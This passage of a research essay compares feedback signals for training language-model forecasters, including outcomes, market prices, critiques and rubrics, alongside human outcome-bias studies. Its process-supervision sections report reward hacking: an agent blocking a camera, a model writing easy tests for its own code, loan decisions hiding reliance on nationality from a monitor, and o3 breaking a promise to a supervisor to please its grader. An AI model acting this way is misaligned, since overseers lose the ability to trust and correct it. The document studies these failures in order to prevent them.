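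The comparison probably exaggerates the harm from noisy outcomes. Levy rescaled the scores within each group of answers, which pushes forecasts towards the extremes when the outcomes are random. That could explain why training on outcomes was worse than training on format alone. In a note added in October 2026, Levy says the rescaling weakens his results for outcome-based training.

Levy also trained models on the prices of 512 heavily traded Polymarket questions. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, gave estimates closer to market prices than those of the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But he measured success by agreement with prices, not with actual outcomes, so the result shows that the model learned to imitate the market but not whether it forecasts well.

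A stronger model (the teacher) can also supply the probabilities that another model (the student) learns from, a method called distillation. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026) describes the same trade-off between noise and bias, and adds that the best teacher is the one whose probabilities are closest to the true ones, which may not be the one that is right most often. A teacher that gives an answer 99% when the true probability is 70% still picks the most likely answer, but its student learns to be overconfident. *SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers* (2026) found that students became more accurate when their teachers' probabilities were closer to the truth.

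With enough outcomes, a student can do better without the teacher. *Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration* (2026) tested how well models predicted whether each of 10,000 complaints would lead to monetary relief. A student trained on the teacher's probabilities did about as well as the teacher. A student trained on outcomes beat the teacher's Brier score by 0.0049 (interval 0.0026 to 0.0073). It beat the other student by only 0.0020, with an interval that just included zero, and each student was trained only once.

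Developers don't have to choose between the two signals. If v is the variance of the averaged outcomes and b is the bias of the price, the best weight for the price is

v / (v + b²)

With a bias of 0.1, the price should get 95% of the weight when only one outcome is available, and 9% when 210 similar outcomes are. In practice nobody knows the bias, so developers choose the weights by judgment. *GLiDE* (2026) puts a weight of 0.7 on the teacher's probabilities and 0.3 on the correct answer. *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (2026) mixes the result of each merger with the market's estimate from a week after the forecast. The market's share starts at 30% when the companies announce the deal and falls to zero as the result approaches.

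### Written critiques and reflection

A sentence can name the cue a model misused, which a probability can't. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, use such sentences to rewrite a model's instructions while leaving its parameters alone. Each round has four steps:

1. The model attempts a small batch of tasks with its current instructions.
2. An evaluator gives each attempt a score and written feedback, such as an error message or a list of requirements the answer failed to meet.
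3. A language model reads the attempts, scores and feedback, and proposes new instructions.
4. The program tries the new instructions on the same batch and keeps them if the score improves.

The results are instructions in ordinary language. One instruction, for questions that require several documents, is to use the second search to look for what is missing, because the first often covers only one of the things the question asks about.

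Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, using a model with 8 billion parameters and six sets of tasks. The average score was 45.2 before training, 48.9 after GRPO and 54.9 after GEPA. GRPO used 24,000 attempts per task set. GEPA used about 3,900 on average, most of them to check new instructions and the rest to learn from. GRPO scored higher on AIME mathematics problems, with 38% against 32%.

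GEPA and GRPO differ in more than the written feedback, because GEPA changes a model's instructions while GRPO changes its parameters. GEPA's results also depended heavily on how it chose which instructions to build on. Its average gain on four of the task sets was 12.4 points, but only 6.1 when it always built on the best instructions so far. That simpler version still beat GRPO, which gained about 2.3 points on those four sets, so the choice of instructions can't account for GEPA's whole advantage.

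The instructions written for the 8-billion-parameter model also raised the average score of GPT-4.1 Mini from 53.0 to 62.0, so they evidently contained information about the tasks that another model could use. Instructions developed on GPT-4.1 Mini itself raised its score to 65.2.

*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) instead uses critiques to update the model's parameters. The model answers, receives a critique and answers again. Training then makes it more likely to give the second answer on its first attempt.

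Whoever writes the critique must know what went wrong. GEPA discards instructions that don't raise the score, which gives some protection against bad advice, but this works poorly when the score depends on luck. If ten events each have a 70% chance of happening, instructions that lead to forecasts of 0.9 will score at least as well as instructions that lead to 0.7 in 38% of such batches. GEPA also builds most often on the instructions that do best on the most individual tasks. Between these two sets, it would choose the overconfident one more than twice as often, because 0.9 scores better whenever the event happens. Its final choice depends on the average score, which would favor 0.7 given enough events.

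Critiques of forecasts have a further problem if the critic already knows the outcome. When an event with a 30% chance happens, a critic can nearly always find evidence that the model seems to have underweighted. The model would then learn to change a sound rule after bad luck, as people do. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* similarly warns that rewarding single outcomes can encourage reasoning that merely rationalizes what happened.

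### Rubrics for the use of evidence

A critic who doesn't know the outcome can't make that mistake. Chai and colleagues used this idea when they trained their forecasting model with a rubric, a list of criteria, each with its own score. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that checking a final answer is the same as using a rubric with one criterion.

Chai's model works in stages. At the end of each one, it writes down its evidence and current probabilities, then clears everything else from its working text. Another language model, GLM-5.2, scores the stage without knowing what happened. It considers five things:

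- whether the searches looked for information that could change the forecast
- whether the sources were reliable and relevant
- whether the reasoning separated facts from assumptions and considered alternatives
- whether the probabilities had a sound basis and changed only when the evidence justified it
- whether the notes preserved the evidence accurately

Each has three criteria, scored 0, 1 or 2, and the reward is their average, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A serious fault, such as an invented fact, makes the reward −1.

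Reinforcement learning used only 680 questions, and the researchers didn't have to wait for any of the answers. The benefit of scoring each stage separately is less clear. GRPO with one rubric score for the whole forecast lowered the untrained model's Brier score on ForecastBench from 0.198 to 0.179, about as much as it did with a score for each stage. Another algorithm, PPO, made almost no difference with a single score but produced the best model with separate scores. These models also started from different versions and organized their research differently, so the scoring may not explain the difference.

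Most of this rubric concerns method, so it is more like the forecasting tournament's course in probabilistic reasoning than like being told which broker to trust. The judge still needs to know something about the subject to decide whether a source is relevant or a probability has a sound basis, but it may not need to forecast better than the model it trains. On 126 Polymarket questions, the judge, GLM-5.2, forecast worse than the best model it trained, with a Brier score of 0.174 against 0.147. But that model had the advantage of the note-taking system, and the sample is small.

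Medicine has firmer standards for judging the use of evidence. *FaithMed* (2026) scores each step of a model's medical reasoning for how faithfully it uses the evidence found so far, then compares that score with those of other steps taken with similar evidence. A model therefore gains no advantage just because it happened to find better studies.

If the judge is consistently wrong about some kind of evidence, the model will learn the same error, and no outcome will correct it. Chai and colleagues work out how much error a rubric can have and still be useful. Ideally, the score for a stage would equal the change it makes in the expected final reward. Such scores push the model in the same direction on average as outcomes do, but with less noise. An imperfect rubric still gives a more accurate update than the final reward if

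b < σ_outcome − σ_rubric

where b is a limit on the typical size of the error the rubric introduces, and the two σ's are the standard deviations of updates based on the final reward and on an ideal rubric. Nobody has shown that Chai's rubric meets this condition.

The condition also applies to a single update. Averaging 100 independent updates cuts the noise from outcomes to a tenth but leaves a consistent error in the rubric unchanged. Like market prices, rubrics have the greatest advantage when outcomes are few. Combining rubrics with outcomes may work better. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a study in which using rubrics for open-ended questions and checkable answers for closed ones beat using either signal alone. In forecasting, both signals could be used on the same question, with the rubric score available immediately and the outcome added once it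 is known.

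## What learners do when they know how they are graded

Learners can also use feedback to work out what their grader rewards. A student who discovers that an examiner likes long answers may write longer ones without learning more about the subject. Learning what the grader rewards does little harm if good work reliably gets good grades, but people who grade decisions tend to reward lucky outcomes.

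### Outcome bias

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician went ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy but killed 8% of patients. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across seven such pairs of cases, success raised the rating by an average of 0.70.

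A bad result can be a fair reason to doubt a decision if the evaluator doesn't know what the decision maker knew. Here the students knew all the probabilities, so they could learn nothing more about the decision from its result. In another experiment, 40 people rated gambles on a fair roulette wheel, using a scale from −30 to 30. They gave the choice of an 80% chance of $300 over a certain $200 an average rating of 7.5 if the gambler won and −6.5 if the gambler lost.

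People show outcome bias even when they reject it in principle. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the 20 students whether outcomes should affect their ratings. Seven said no and one was unsure. Four of the eight said they had ignored the outcomes, but all four had rated successes higher. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the experiment with 692 people and found the bias again (*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, 2023).

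Outcome bias is another reason to hide the outcome from whoever judges a model's reasoning, as Chai and colleagues did. Likely outcomes may also affect how hard people try. Lewis and Simmons (2020) found that people are more motivated to improve their chances of success when those chances are already high. They suggest that people judge a decision partly by its likely outcome.

### Accountability for process or for results

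Psychologists distinguish process accountability, where people expect to justify how they reached a judgment, from outcome accountability, where they expect to answer only for the result. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, note that most researchers have favored process accountability. They cite a study by Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) in which outcome accountability reduced complex thinking when people judged the attitudes of others. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared outcome accountability to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter, because it adds pressure without guidance.

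Later experiments had less consistent results. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reported three studies with multiple-cue tasks. Process accountability led to better judgments than outcome accountability when each cue contributed separately to the answer, but not when the meaning of one cue depended on another. The researchers explain that process accountability helps people analyse cues one at a time, which isn't enough when the cues interact. *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use* found no benefit from process accountability. A dissertation, *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), found that accountability generally didn't improve performance on highly random tasks and sometimes made it worse.

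In the largest of these experiments, Chang and colleagues randomly assigned 1,850 people to one of three kinds of accountability in the fourth year of the IARPA forecasting tournament. Everyone took a 90-minute course in forecasting and then had ten months to forecast up to 137 political and economic events. One group received scores for accuracy, another for process, and a third for both equally. The researchers told the process group that bad luck on a question would not lower their scores.

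Half of the process score depended on activities that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often and linking to sources. The other half came from forecasters outside the experiment, who rated how useful each written explanation was and how well it applied what the course taught. These raters could also change their own forecasts after reading an explanation.

| Accountable for | Brier score of the group's average forecast | Readings that led a rater to change a forecast |
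| --- | --- | --- |
| Process | 0.165 | 10.6% |
| Both | 0.149 | 9.9% |
| Outcomes | 0.139 | 8.2% |

Outcome accountability produced the most accurate forecasts, and its lead over process accountability was larger on questions later in the season. Among individuals, the difference in Brier score was small, about 0.009, and it was absent at the start of the season. (The paper's Brier scores are double those given here.)

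The groups differed in their feedback as well as their incentives. All of them learned the outcomes, but the process group didn't see its accuracy scores until the season ended. The process score may also have rewarded the wrong things. Careful forecasters may link to more sources because they have read more, in which case rewarding links won't make other people equally careful.

The process group's explanations were the most persuasive, but when raters changed their forecasts, they gained no more accuracy from these explanations than from the other groups'. Beck (2017), introducing an interview with Philip Tetlock, one of the researchers, notes that accountability can lead people to conform to their audience's views.

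### The safety case for supervising process

Many AI safety researchers favor supervising a model's process because of what a capable model might do to get a good result. The research organisation Ought (2022) gives the example of an AI business adviser. Developers could train it on business returns, so that it learns to take actions that look good in hindsight, or train it to imitate actions that look good in advance to a human supervisor with AI tools to help evaluate them.

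Ought prefers the second approach for two reasons. It works for tasks with no usable outcomes, such as policy decisions and forecasts of the distant future. It also gives a powerful system less reason to game the measure of success. An adviser rewarded for reported profits, for example, might learn to raise the reported figure without improving the business.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned this idea into a training method called myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Its purpose is to prevent a model from learning plans in which an early action sets up an undeserved reward later. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the credit for the action at step i includes all the later rewards:

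r_i + γr_(i+1) + γ²r_(i+2) + …

Here r_i is the reward at step i, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. MONA replaces the later rewards with an overseer's approval, a_i:

r_i + a_i

The overseer's approval is an estimate of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing the results. The model can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways the overseer understands and expects to work.

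In one test, a simulated agent got a point for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ended the session when it detected a box going in, so the agent was supposed to get only one point. If it blocked the camera first, it could push in a second box and get another point. Ordinary training gives the blocking move credit for that extra point. With MONA, the move gets only its immediate reward, which is a small penalty for taking time, plus any approval from the overseer. An overseer with no reason to think the move is useful will not approve it, even if they don't realize it is a trick.

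The other two tests used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash:

- **Writing tests for its own code.** The model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but easy tests, so its programs passed them and did badly on better tests that the researchers had kept back. With MONA, it got lower rewards in training but wrote better programs.
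- **Reviewing loan applications.** The model summarised each application without the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary alone. In this artificial data, nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly. With ordinary training, the model's decisions came to depend on nationality, although a monitor found almost no mention of it in the summaries. With MONA, they didn't, and the model did about as well as it could without that information.

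Both training methods used the same rewards, including rewards for the first step, so scoring individual steps was not enough to prevent the problem. The methods differed in whether the first step also got credit for what happened in the second.

The approval must not depend on outcomes either. In a variant of the loan test, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's approval with the score a fixed copy of the model achieved using each summary, and the decisions again came to depend on nationality. This rules out the automated method of labeling steps in mathematics, which scores a step by how often a model goes on to reach the right answer.

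MONA can make a model less capable, because the model won't learn good strategies that its overseer fails to recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous move by AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Top players thought the move was a mistake until the game was over. In January 2025, the researchers thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring first. They intended MONA for systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate.

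### Reasoning that only looks sound

An overseer's approval can be wrong too. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA removes a model's incentive to influence later rewards, but not its incentive to influence the approval of its current action. A model can still learn to give answers that sound convincing or agree with the overseer. In the forecasting tournament, people who were accountable for their reasoning wrote persuasive explanations although they had no need to deceive anyone, which suggests that this concern is realistic.

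Rewarding a model's visible reasoning can also make that reasoning less informative. If a monitor reads the reasoning and lowers the reward for signs of cheating, the model can avoid the penalty by no longer cheating or by no longer showing signs of it, and the monitor can't distinguish the two. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, warn that a monitor that is useful early in training may therefore miss cheating later.

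Hu and colleagues propose using the monitor differently. When it detects cheating, the algorithm confines what the model learns from that answer to a separate set of parameters, which the developers remove after training. In their experiments, this could prevent even kinds of cheating the monitor missed, but they tested only small models and simple monitors.

Forecasting is a special case because a model usually can't influence the events it predicts. If the reward is a Brier score and the model has no access to later news, the best way to raise its average reward is to give accurate probabilities. A reward based on a judge's rating of its reasoning is easier to game. Ought's concern about gaming therefore applies less to short-term forecasts of public events than to an adviser whose own actions affect the results. Ought's other argument, that some tasks have no usable outcomes, applies fully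 to forecasts about the distant future.

### Measuring reward-seeking

A model may behave well because its developers want it to or because it expects its grader to reward good behavior. As long as the two agree, its behavior can't show which is the reason. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behavior depends on what it believes its grader rewards. They measured it by changing those beliefs:

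1. They used a language model to write thousands of documents, such as news articles and internal memos, about a grader and another authority with opposite preferences. In one set, for example, the grader prefers single quotation marks in computer code and the company's leadership prefers double ones. In the other set, the preferences are reversed.
2. They trained one copy of a model on each set.
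3. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared how often each used single quotation marks.

If the first copy uses them more often, the model is following the grader. The documents have to contrast the grader's preference with someone else's, because a model that learned only the grader's preference might generalize it to everyone.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three models, one trained to please users, one the grader and one the company's leadership. The method usually identified whom each model had been trained to please. But on three of four sets of coding tasks, the model trained to please users seemed to favor the grader slightly.

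They then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at four points during a reinforcement learning run without safety training. The later versions followed the grader more on questions of coding style, though the increase was clear on some sets of tasks and uncertain on others. The results changed much less when the documents described cases where two other authorities disagreed.

In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing its task. The documents described the grader as rewarding either task completion or honesty, and the company's leaders as wanting the other. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

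| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

When the documents described a grader that rewards honesty, the later version of the model kept its promise more often than the earlier one. A developer who tested only that condition would have concluded that training had made the model more honest.

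These results don't show how the released o3 behaves, and reinforcement learning may not always have this effect. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports a failed attempt to reproduce the finding with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. That was a small project done during a training course, but it is a reason to test each model separately.

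### Why such habits spread

In December 2026, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduced a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. A related paper, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In a simplified form of training, each round multiplies the probability of every answer by its score, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The share of answers with a given trait then changes by

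covariance of the trait and the score / average score

Suppose a model thinks about the grader in 20% of its answers, and these score 0.6 on average while the others score 0.5. The covariance between thinking about the grader and score is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.016. Dividing this by the average score of 0.52 gives the increase in the share of such answers, about 3 percentage points, which brings it to 23%. If the scores stay the same, the share reaches 61% after ten rounds.

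A trait can become more common without causing higher scores. In a simulation in *Trait Hitchhiking*, the reward depended only on a hidden measure of quality. Traits still spread if they tended to occur in high-quality answers and became rarer if they tended to occur in low-quality ones, though a trait that no answer showed could not spread.

More varied training may favor strategies that work across many tasks, such as reward-seeking. Suppose training covers ten kinds of task equally. A trick that works on only one kind helps in a tenth of the rounds, while working out what the grader wants could help in all of them. *Physics of RL* supports this hypothesis with a simple mathematical model in which reward-seeking can start out very rare and still come to dominate if the training is varied enough.

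This advantage lasts only as long as thinking about the grader raises the score. If a model can already do a task well without thinking about the grader, and the grader has no faults to exploit, the covariance is zero and training on that task doesn't spread the habit.

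## Which findings about people carry over to models

People may learn too little from outcomes because they forget or apply a good rule inconsistently, and a model may have neither weakness. They may also learn too little because outcomes are missing or misleading, which is a problem for any learner, however good its memory.

A model can learn from outcomes through training, which changes its parameters, or through in-context learning, where the prompt contains past cases and the parameters stay fixed. In-context learning is closer to the outcome feedback people get, because the model reads the true value beside each set of cues instead of receiving only a score.

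### Learning cues from examples

In *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the closest counterpart to a cue-learning experiment. They gave language models tables of past cases, each with up to five yes-or-no features and an outcome. The models estimated the probability of a positive outcome in a new case and made decisions about it under nine different sets of possible losses. The researchers calculated how much greater the average loss from those decisions would be than from the best ones, as a share of the largest possible loss.

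Four models, including GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning, always made the best decision with one feature or none. GPT-5.5's extra cost was 0.5% with three features and 2.1% with five. These models are no longer the strongest available, so newer ones may do better.

Most of the remaining error seems to come from how the models used the table. The prompt didn't mention that the chance of a positive outcome depended only on how many features were present. With five features, each table had 300 cases, 50 for each possible number of features present. The share of positive outcomes among the 50 cases with the same number as the new case would have given the exact answer. GPT-5.5 seems to have counted only cases that matched the new one on every feature, because its excess error falls to about zero when measured against the share of positive outcomes among those cases. A new case with two or three features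 present had only about five exact matches, and a share based on five cases typically misses a true probability of 50% by about 20 points.

Across all the models, the same change of standard lowered the extra cost by 25%, though it raised the cost for a few. People seem to have the opposite habit. In experiments by Newell and his colleagues, they added up the cues even when the task didn't follow a linear rule.

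Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, gave models up to 49 noisy examples of an unknown function of one to four numerical cues, then had them predict its value at a new point. The models' errors were well below those from copying the nearest example and close to those of Gaussian process regression, a flexible statistical method that was set up here for the correct kind of function.

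Extra inputs hardly hurt the models' performance, although extra cues slow people down. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because 49 examples are far apart in four dimensions, and even the regression may have had little to learn from them. The models' predictions also fitted smooth functions less well than functions that change over short distances. Part of this difference came from how Akata and colleagues measured fit, but some remained after a correction. People, by contrast, start by looking for a straight rising line.

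Models also seem better than people at acting on what they have learned. Even late in Castellan's experiment, students sometimes chose the less likely arrow. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), all five language models nearly always picked the more likely outcome, and did so more often than people. In a gambling task, they also moved to the better card decks faster than people did.

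Real data can be harder for language models. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Forced Outage Risk Prediction* (2026), the best conventional machine-learning model beat the best language model at predicting power outages by 0.04 to 0.13, on a score that runs from 0 to 1 and gives rare and common outcomes equal weight.

None of these experiments varied the feedback as the human experiments did. *Centaur* (2024) describes a model whose data include three multiple-cue experiments with 232 people, but that model is meant to predict what people do, so it can't show how well a model would learn the task itself. The task used by Sun and colleagues would allow a comparison between kinds of feedback. They rewarded a model with 8 billion parameters for getting close to the true probability, and its estimates improved. Training a second copy on the outcomes alone would show how many more cases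 it needs to reach the same accuracy.

### Using cues in the wrong direction

People do badly when the names of the cues suggest the wrong relations, and some models do too. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked small open models whether short German chat messages came from a person or an AI. He used the lens model to compare the weights the models gave to 34 properties of the text with the best weights. Matching (G) was between −0.49 and −0.61 for four of the models after post-training, the stage that turns a language model into an assistant. These models treated long words, nouns and adjectives as signs of AI writing, but in these messages the AI used more verbs and a more varied vocabulary.

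The messages contained usable clues to whether an AI or a person wrote them. Given one AI and one human message, a simple classifier based on word frequencies would rank the AI message as more AI-like about 89% of the time. Gemma 3 12B, one of the four models, did so only 28% of the time, well below chance. Larger commercial models did better in a pilot test, so this problem may mainly affect small models.

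Showing the models outcomes corrected part of the error. With 16 labelled messages in the prompt, the share of pairs that the post-trained version of Gemma 3 4B ranked correctly rose from 31% to 42%. For the version without post-training, it rose from 44% to 63%. Two examples hardly helped either version. We would expect this if the models start with a mistaken prior that evidence can shift but not quickly remove. Laubrock didn't test telling the models which way each property pointed, so we don't know whether task information would have worked faster, as it does for people.

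A model can recognise a cue without using it. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) tested 13 language models on 500 invented worlds and found that models that could identify the same evidence differed greatly in how they relied on it in their final judgments. People showed a similar gap between knowing a rule and using it, though their main problem was applying the rule inconsistently.

### Memory and consistency

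A model doesn't need to remember individual cases when it learns through training, but a model that learns from its prompt still has a limited memory. It must either reread a growing record before every prediction or work from a summary. Anand, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Latent Contexts Enable Efficient Online Learning in Transformers*, studied this with a task much like Rose's three brokers, in which a learner must find out which of several experts to trust. A standard method gives each expert a weight and multiplies it by a fixed factor whenever that expert is right. This method stores only one number per expert, regardless of the number of rounds.

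Anand and colleagues trained a small model with a slot for carrying information from one round to the next. It did better than two much larger language models that wrote themselves notes, though the larger models had no special training for the task. Written summaries could still help a language model adapt. A model that summarizes its experience poorly may therefore learn less from 1,000 outcomes than one would expect.

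Small models can also have a problem with feedback that people don't. In *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), five models with up to 1.2 billion parameters became more likely to repeat a command after seeing a record that it had failed. Most of the effect came from the mere presence of the command in the prompt, which led the models to copy it.

Inconsistency is easier to fix in models, because a developer can ask for several independent answers and average them. Suppose a model's consistency (R_s) is 0.80, the average for people. The random part then makes up 36% of the variance in its judgments. Averaging seven answers divides that part by seven and raises consistency to

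√(0.64 / (0.64 + 0.36/7)) ≈ 0.96

People can't easily do this, because they remember their earlier answers. But random inconsistency may not be what limits models. In the tests by Turtel and his colleagues, taking the median of seven forecasts made little difference to the untrained model's performance.

Some inconsistency comes from the wording of the question, and repeating the same question won't remove it. In Laubrock's study, the version of OLMo 2 without post-training called 89% of the chat messages AI-written when the question listed the options in one order and none when it listed them in the other. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* found that models' sentences for two fictional crimes varied less than those of 123 retired judges. But different judges have different policies, so this is weak evidence about whether a model is more consistent than one person.

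### Kind and wicked environments

Improving the learner doesn't correct for misleading outcomes. Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, compare the setting in which someone learns with the setting in which they use what they have learned. The environment is kind if the two match, apart from random error, and wicked if they differ systematically. A kind environment can be very noisy. More cases reduce the effect of noise, but in a wicked environment they may only make the learner more confident in a misleading lesson.

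For example, a manager who uses a test to choose job applicants never sees how people with low scores would have performed. The local university may lower its standards, so that new applicants differ from earlier ones. Those who get the job may also succeed because they have good mentors.

Models, like managers, are affected when the relation between a cue and the outcome changes. Laubrock trained copies of a model on about 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of whether news articles were written by AI or by people. The copies' answers improved on newspaper and textbook texts but became reversed on chat messages, because properties that mark AI writing in news can mark human writing in chat. Training on more news articles would not have fixed the problem.

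Predictions that alter events can make a bad forecaster look good. Hogarth and colleagues retell the story of a New York physician famous for spotting typhoid early. He felt his patients' tongues before making the diagnosis and spread the disease with his hands.

Acting on a correct prediction can also make it look wrong. Suppose a group of patients has a 30% risk of a complication, treatment cuts that risk to 10%, and doctors treat anyone whose predicted risk is above 20%. If a model correctly predicts 30%, the doctors treat these patients and only 10% have the complication. After retraining on those results, the model predicts 10%, so the doctors stop treating them and the risk returns to 30%. Each round of retraining reverses the last. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) describes an earlier proof that repeated retraining converges on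 a stable model under certain conditions, including that the population responds weakly enough to the model. That proof assumes the developers see everyone's outcome.

### Outcomes for chosen cases only

In 1978 Einhorn and Hogarth used this kind of missing information to explain why people stay confident in poor judgment. Suppose 60 of 100 applicants would succeed in a job, and a manager hires 20 by a rule that is no better than chance. About 12 of the 20 will succeed, so the rule appears to work 60% of the time, which gives the manager some reason to trust it. About 48 of the 80 rejected applicants would also have succeeded, but nobody finds out that their success rate would have been the same. If good mentoring raises the number of successful hires to 16, the rule will appear to work 80% of the time.

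A model that learns only from the people it accepts can get worse with each round of retraining. Valdrighi and colleagues prove this with an example that can be read as a lender whose applicants are 90% type A and 10% type B, all of whom would repay. The model has one adjustable number, and raising it increases the estimated chance of repayment for type B and lowers it for type A. If the lender starts by accepting only type B, they all repay, so retraining raises the number as far as it will go. The model then gives type A, 90% of the applicants, its lowest possible estimate. A more flexible model could avoid this error, but it would still have no outcomes for type A.

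One proposed method sets upper and lower limits on how likely rejected loan applicants are to repay, then trains the model against the worst case within those limits. In lending simulations, this performed nearly as well as training with everyone's outcomes. The method needs reasonable limits, which must come from a source other than the missing outcomes.

Medicine has the same problem when only some patients get a definitive test. Researchers have known since at least 1983 that estimating a diagnosis's accuracy from only those patients can bias the result, according to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026).

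People don't always do worse with selective feedback. The experiments in *Constructivist Coding* found no loss of performance, and people seemed to fill in the missing outcomes from their general knowledge of the task. That should work when the knowledge is right. But a manager who assumes that rejected applicants would have failed will fill in their outcomes as failures without testing that assumption.

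Forecasts of public events mostly avoid this difficulty, because an election has a winner whatever the model predicted. But the outcomes can take a long time to arrive, which tempts developers to use a quicker substitute. In *Learning through Discernment* (2026), small customer-service agents learned from conversations that seemed to end well, but the simulated customers couldn't see whether the agent had done what they asked. For the larger agent, only 47 of the 232 conversations accepted for training had succeeded, and it got worse at the tasks it practised. Training on the true outcomes also lowered its overall score, so the bad feedback wasn't the only cause.

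### How many outcomes it takes

Suppose a rule for choosing between two options is right 55% of the time, and we want to distinguish it from guessing. We accept a 5% chance of a false alarm if the true rate is 50%, using a two-sided test, and a 20% chance of missing a true rate of 55%. The number of independent outcomes we need is

n = (1.96 × √(0.50 × 0.50) + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45))² / (0.55 − 0.50)² ≈ 783

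Distinguishing a rule that is right 55% of the time from one that is right 50% of the time takes about 1,565 outcomes for each rule if they are tested on separate sets of cases. A training algorithm can change a model without a significance test, but the information in the outcomes still limits what it can learn from them.

A company that hires 20 people a year would need about 39 years to collect 783 outcomes. A forecasting team could open 1,000 questions on the same day and have enough outcomes after six months, provided the questions are independent. If being right on any two questions is correlated at just 0.01, the 1,000 outcomes provide only as much information as about 91 independent ones, and adding more questions from that period could never raise that figure above 100. The team would then need about nine separate six-month periods, or four and a half years. By then, the relations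 between cues and outcomes may have changed.

The probabilities of rare events are even harder to learn. An event with a 1% probability has a 37% chance of never occurring in 100 cases. With the same error rates, it takes about 980 cases to tell a 1% risk from a 2% risk. *On the descriptive value of the reliance on small-samples assumption* (Erev, Cohen and Yakobi, 2022) discusses evidence that people who learn from experience give rare events too little weight, perhaps because they rely on only a few past cases. A model that trains on every case can avoid this problem, but it still needs many cases to learn how likely a rare event is.

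### When each signal should have the advantage

The table combines these limits with the earlier experiments on feedback. Most of it is inference, because researchers have rarely compared the signals on the same forecasting task.

| Signal | Conditions that should favor it | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outcome rewards | Many nearly independent outcomes arrive quickly, for all cases, and the relations stay stable | Inference from studies of outcome training alone |
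| Probability targets | Similar events are few, and the estimates have less error than an average of the available outcomes | The arithmetic is certain. The evidence from models is limited, mainly Levy's small experiments. |
| Scores for reasoning | Outcomes come late or never, and the judge can recognise good use of evidence | Inference, mainly from Chai's model |
| Information about the cues | The learner expects the wrong direction or shape, and someone knows the right one | Experiments support this in people. For models it is inference. |

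When conditions change, general advice, such as looking up how often similar events have happened, probably works better than fixed weights for particular cues. This too is an inference. The weights can become wrong without anyone noticing, while the advice leads the model to look for newer evidence.

No signal in the table can fully replace outcomes that nobody has seen. A judge who learned about hiring from the same 20 employees would have the same gap in knowledge as the manager and pass it on through the scores. The most direct remedy is to hire a random sample of the applicants the rule would reject and see how they do. Even if the rule's choices succeed 80% of the time and the others 60%, the company would need about 82 of each to detect the difference with the same error rates.
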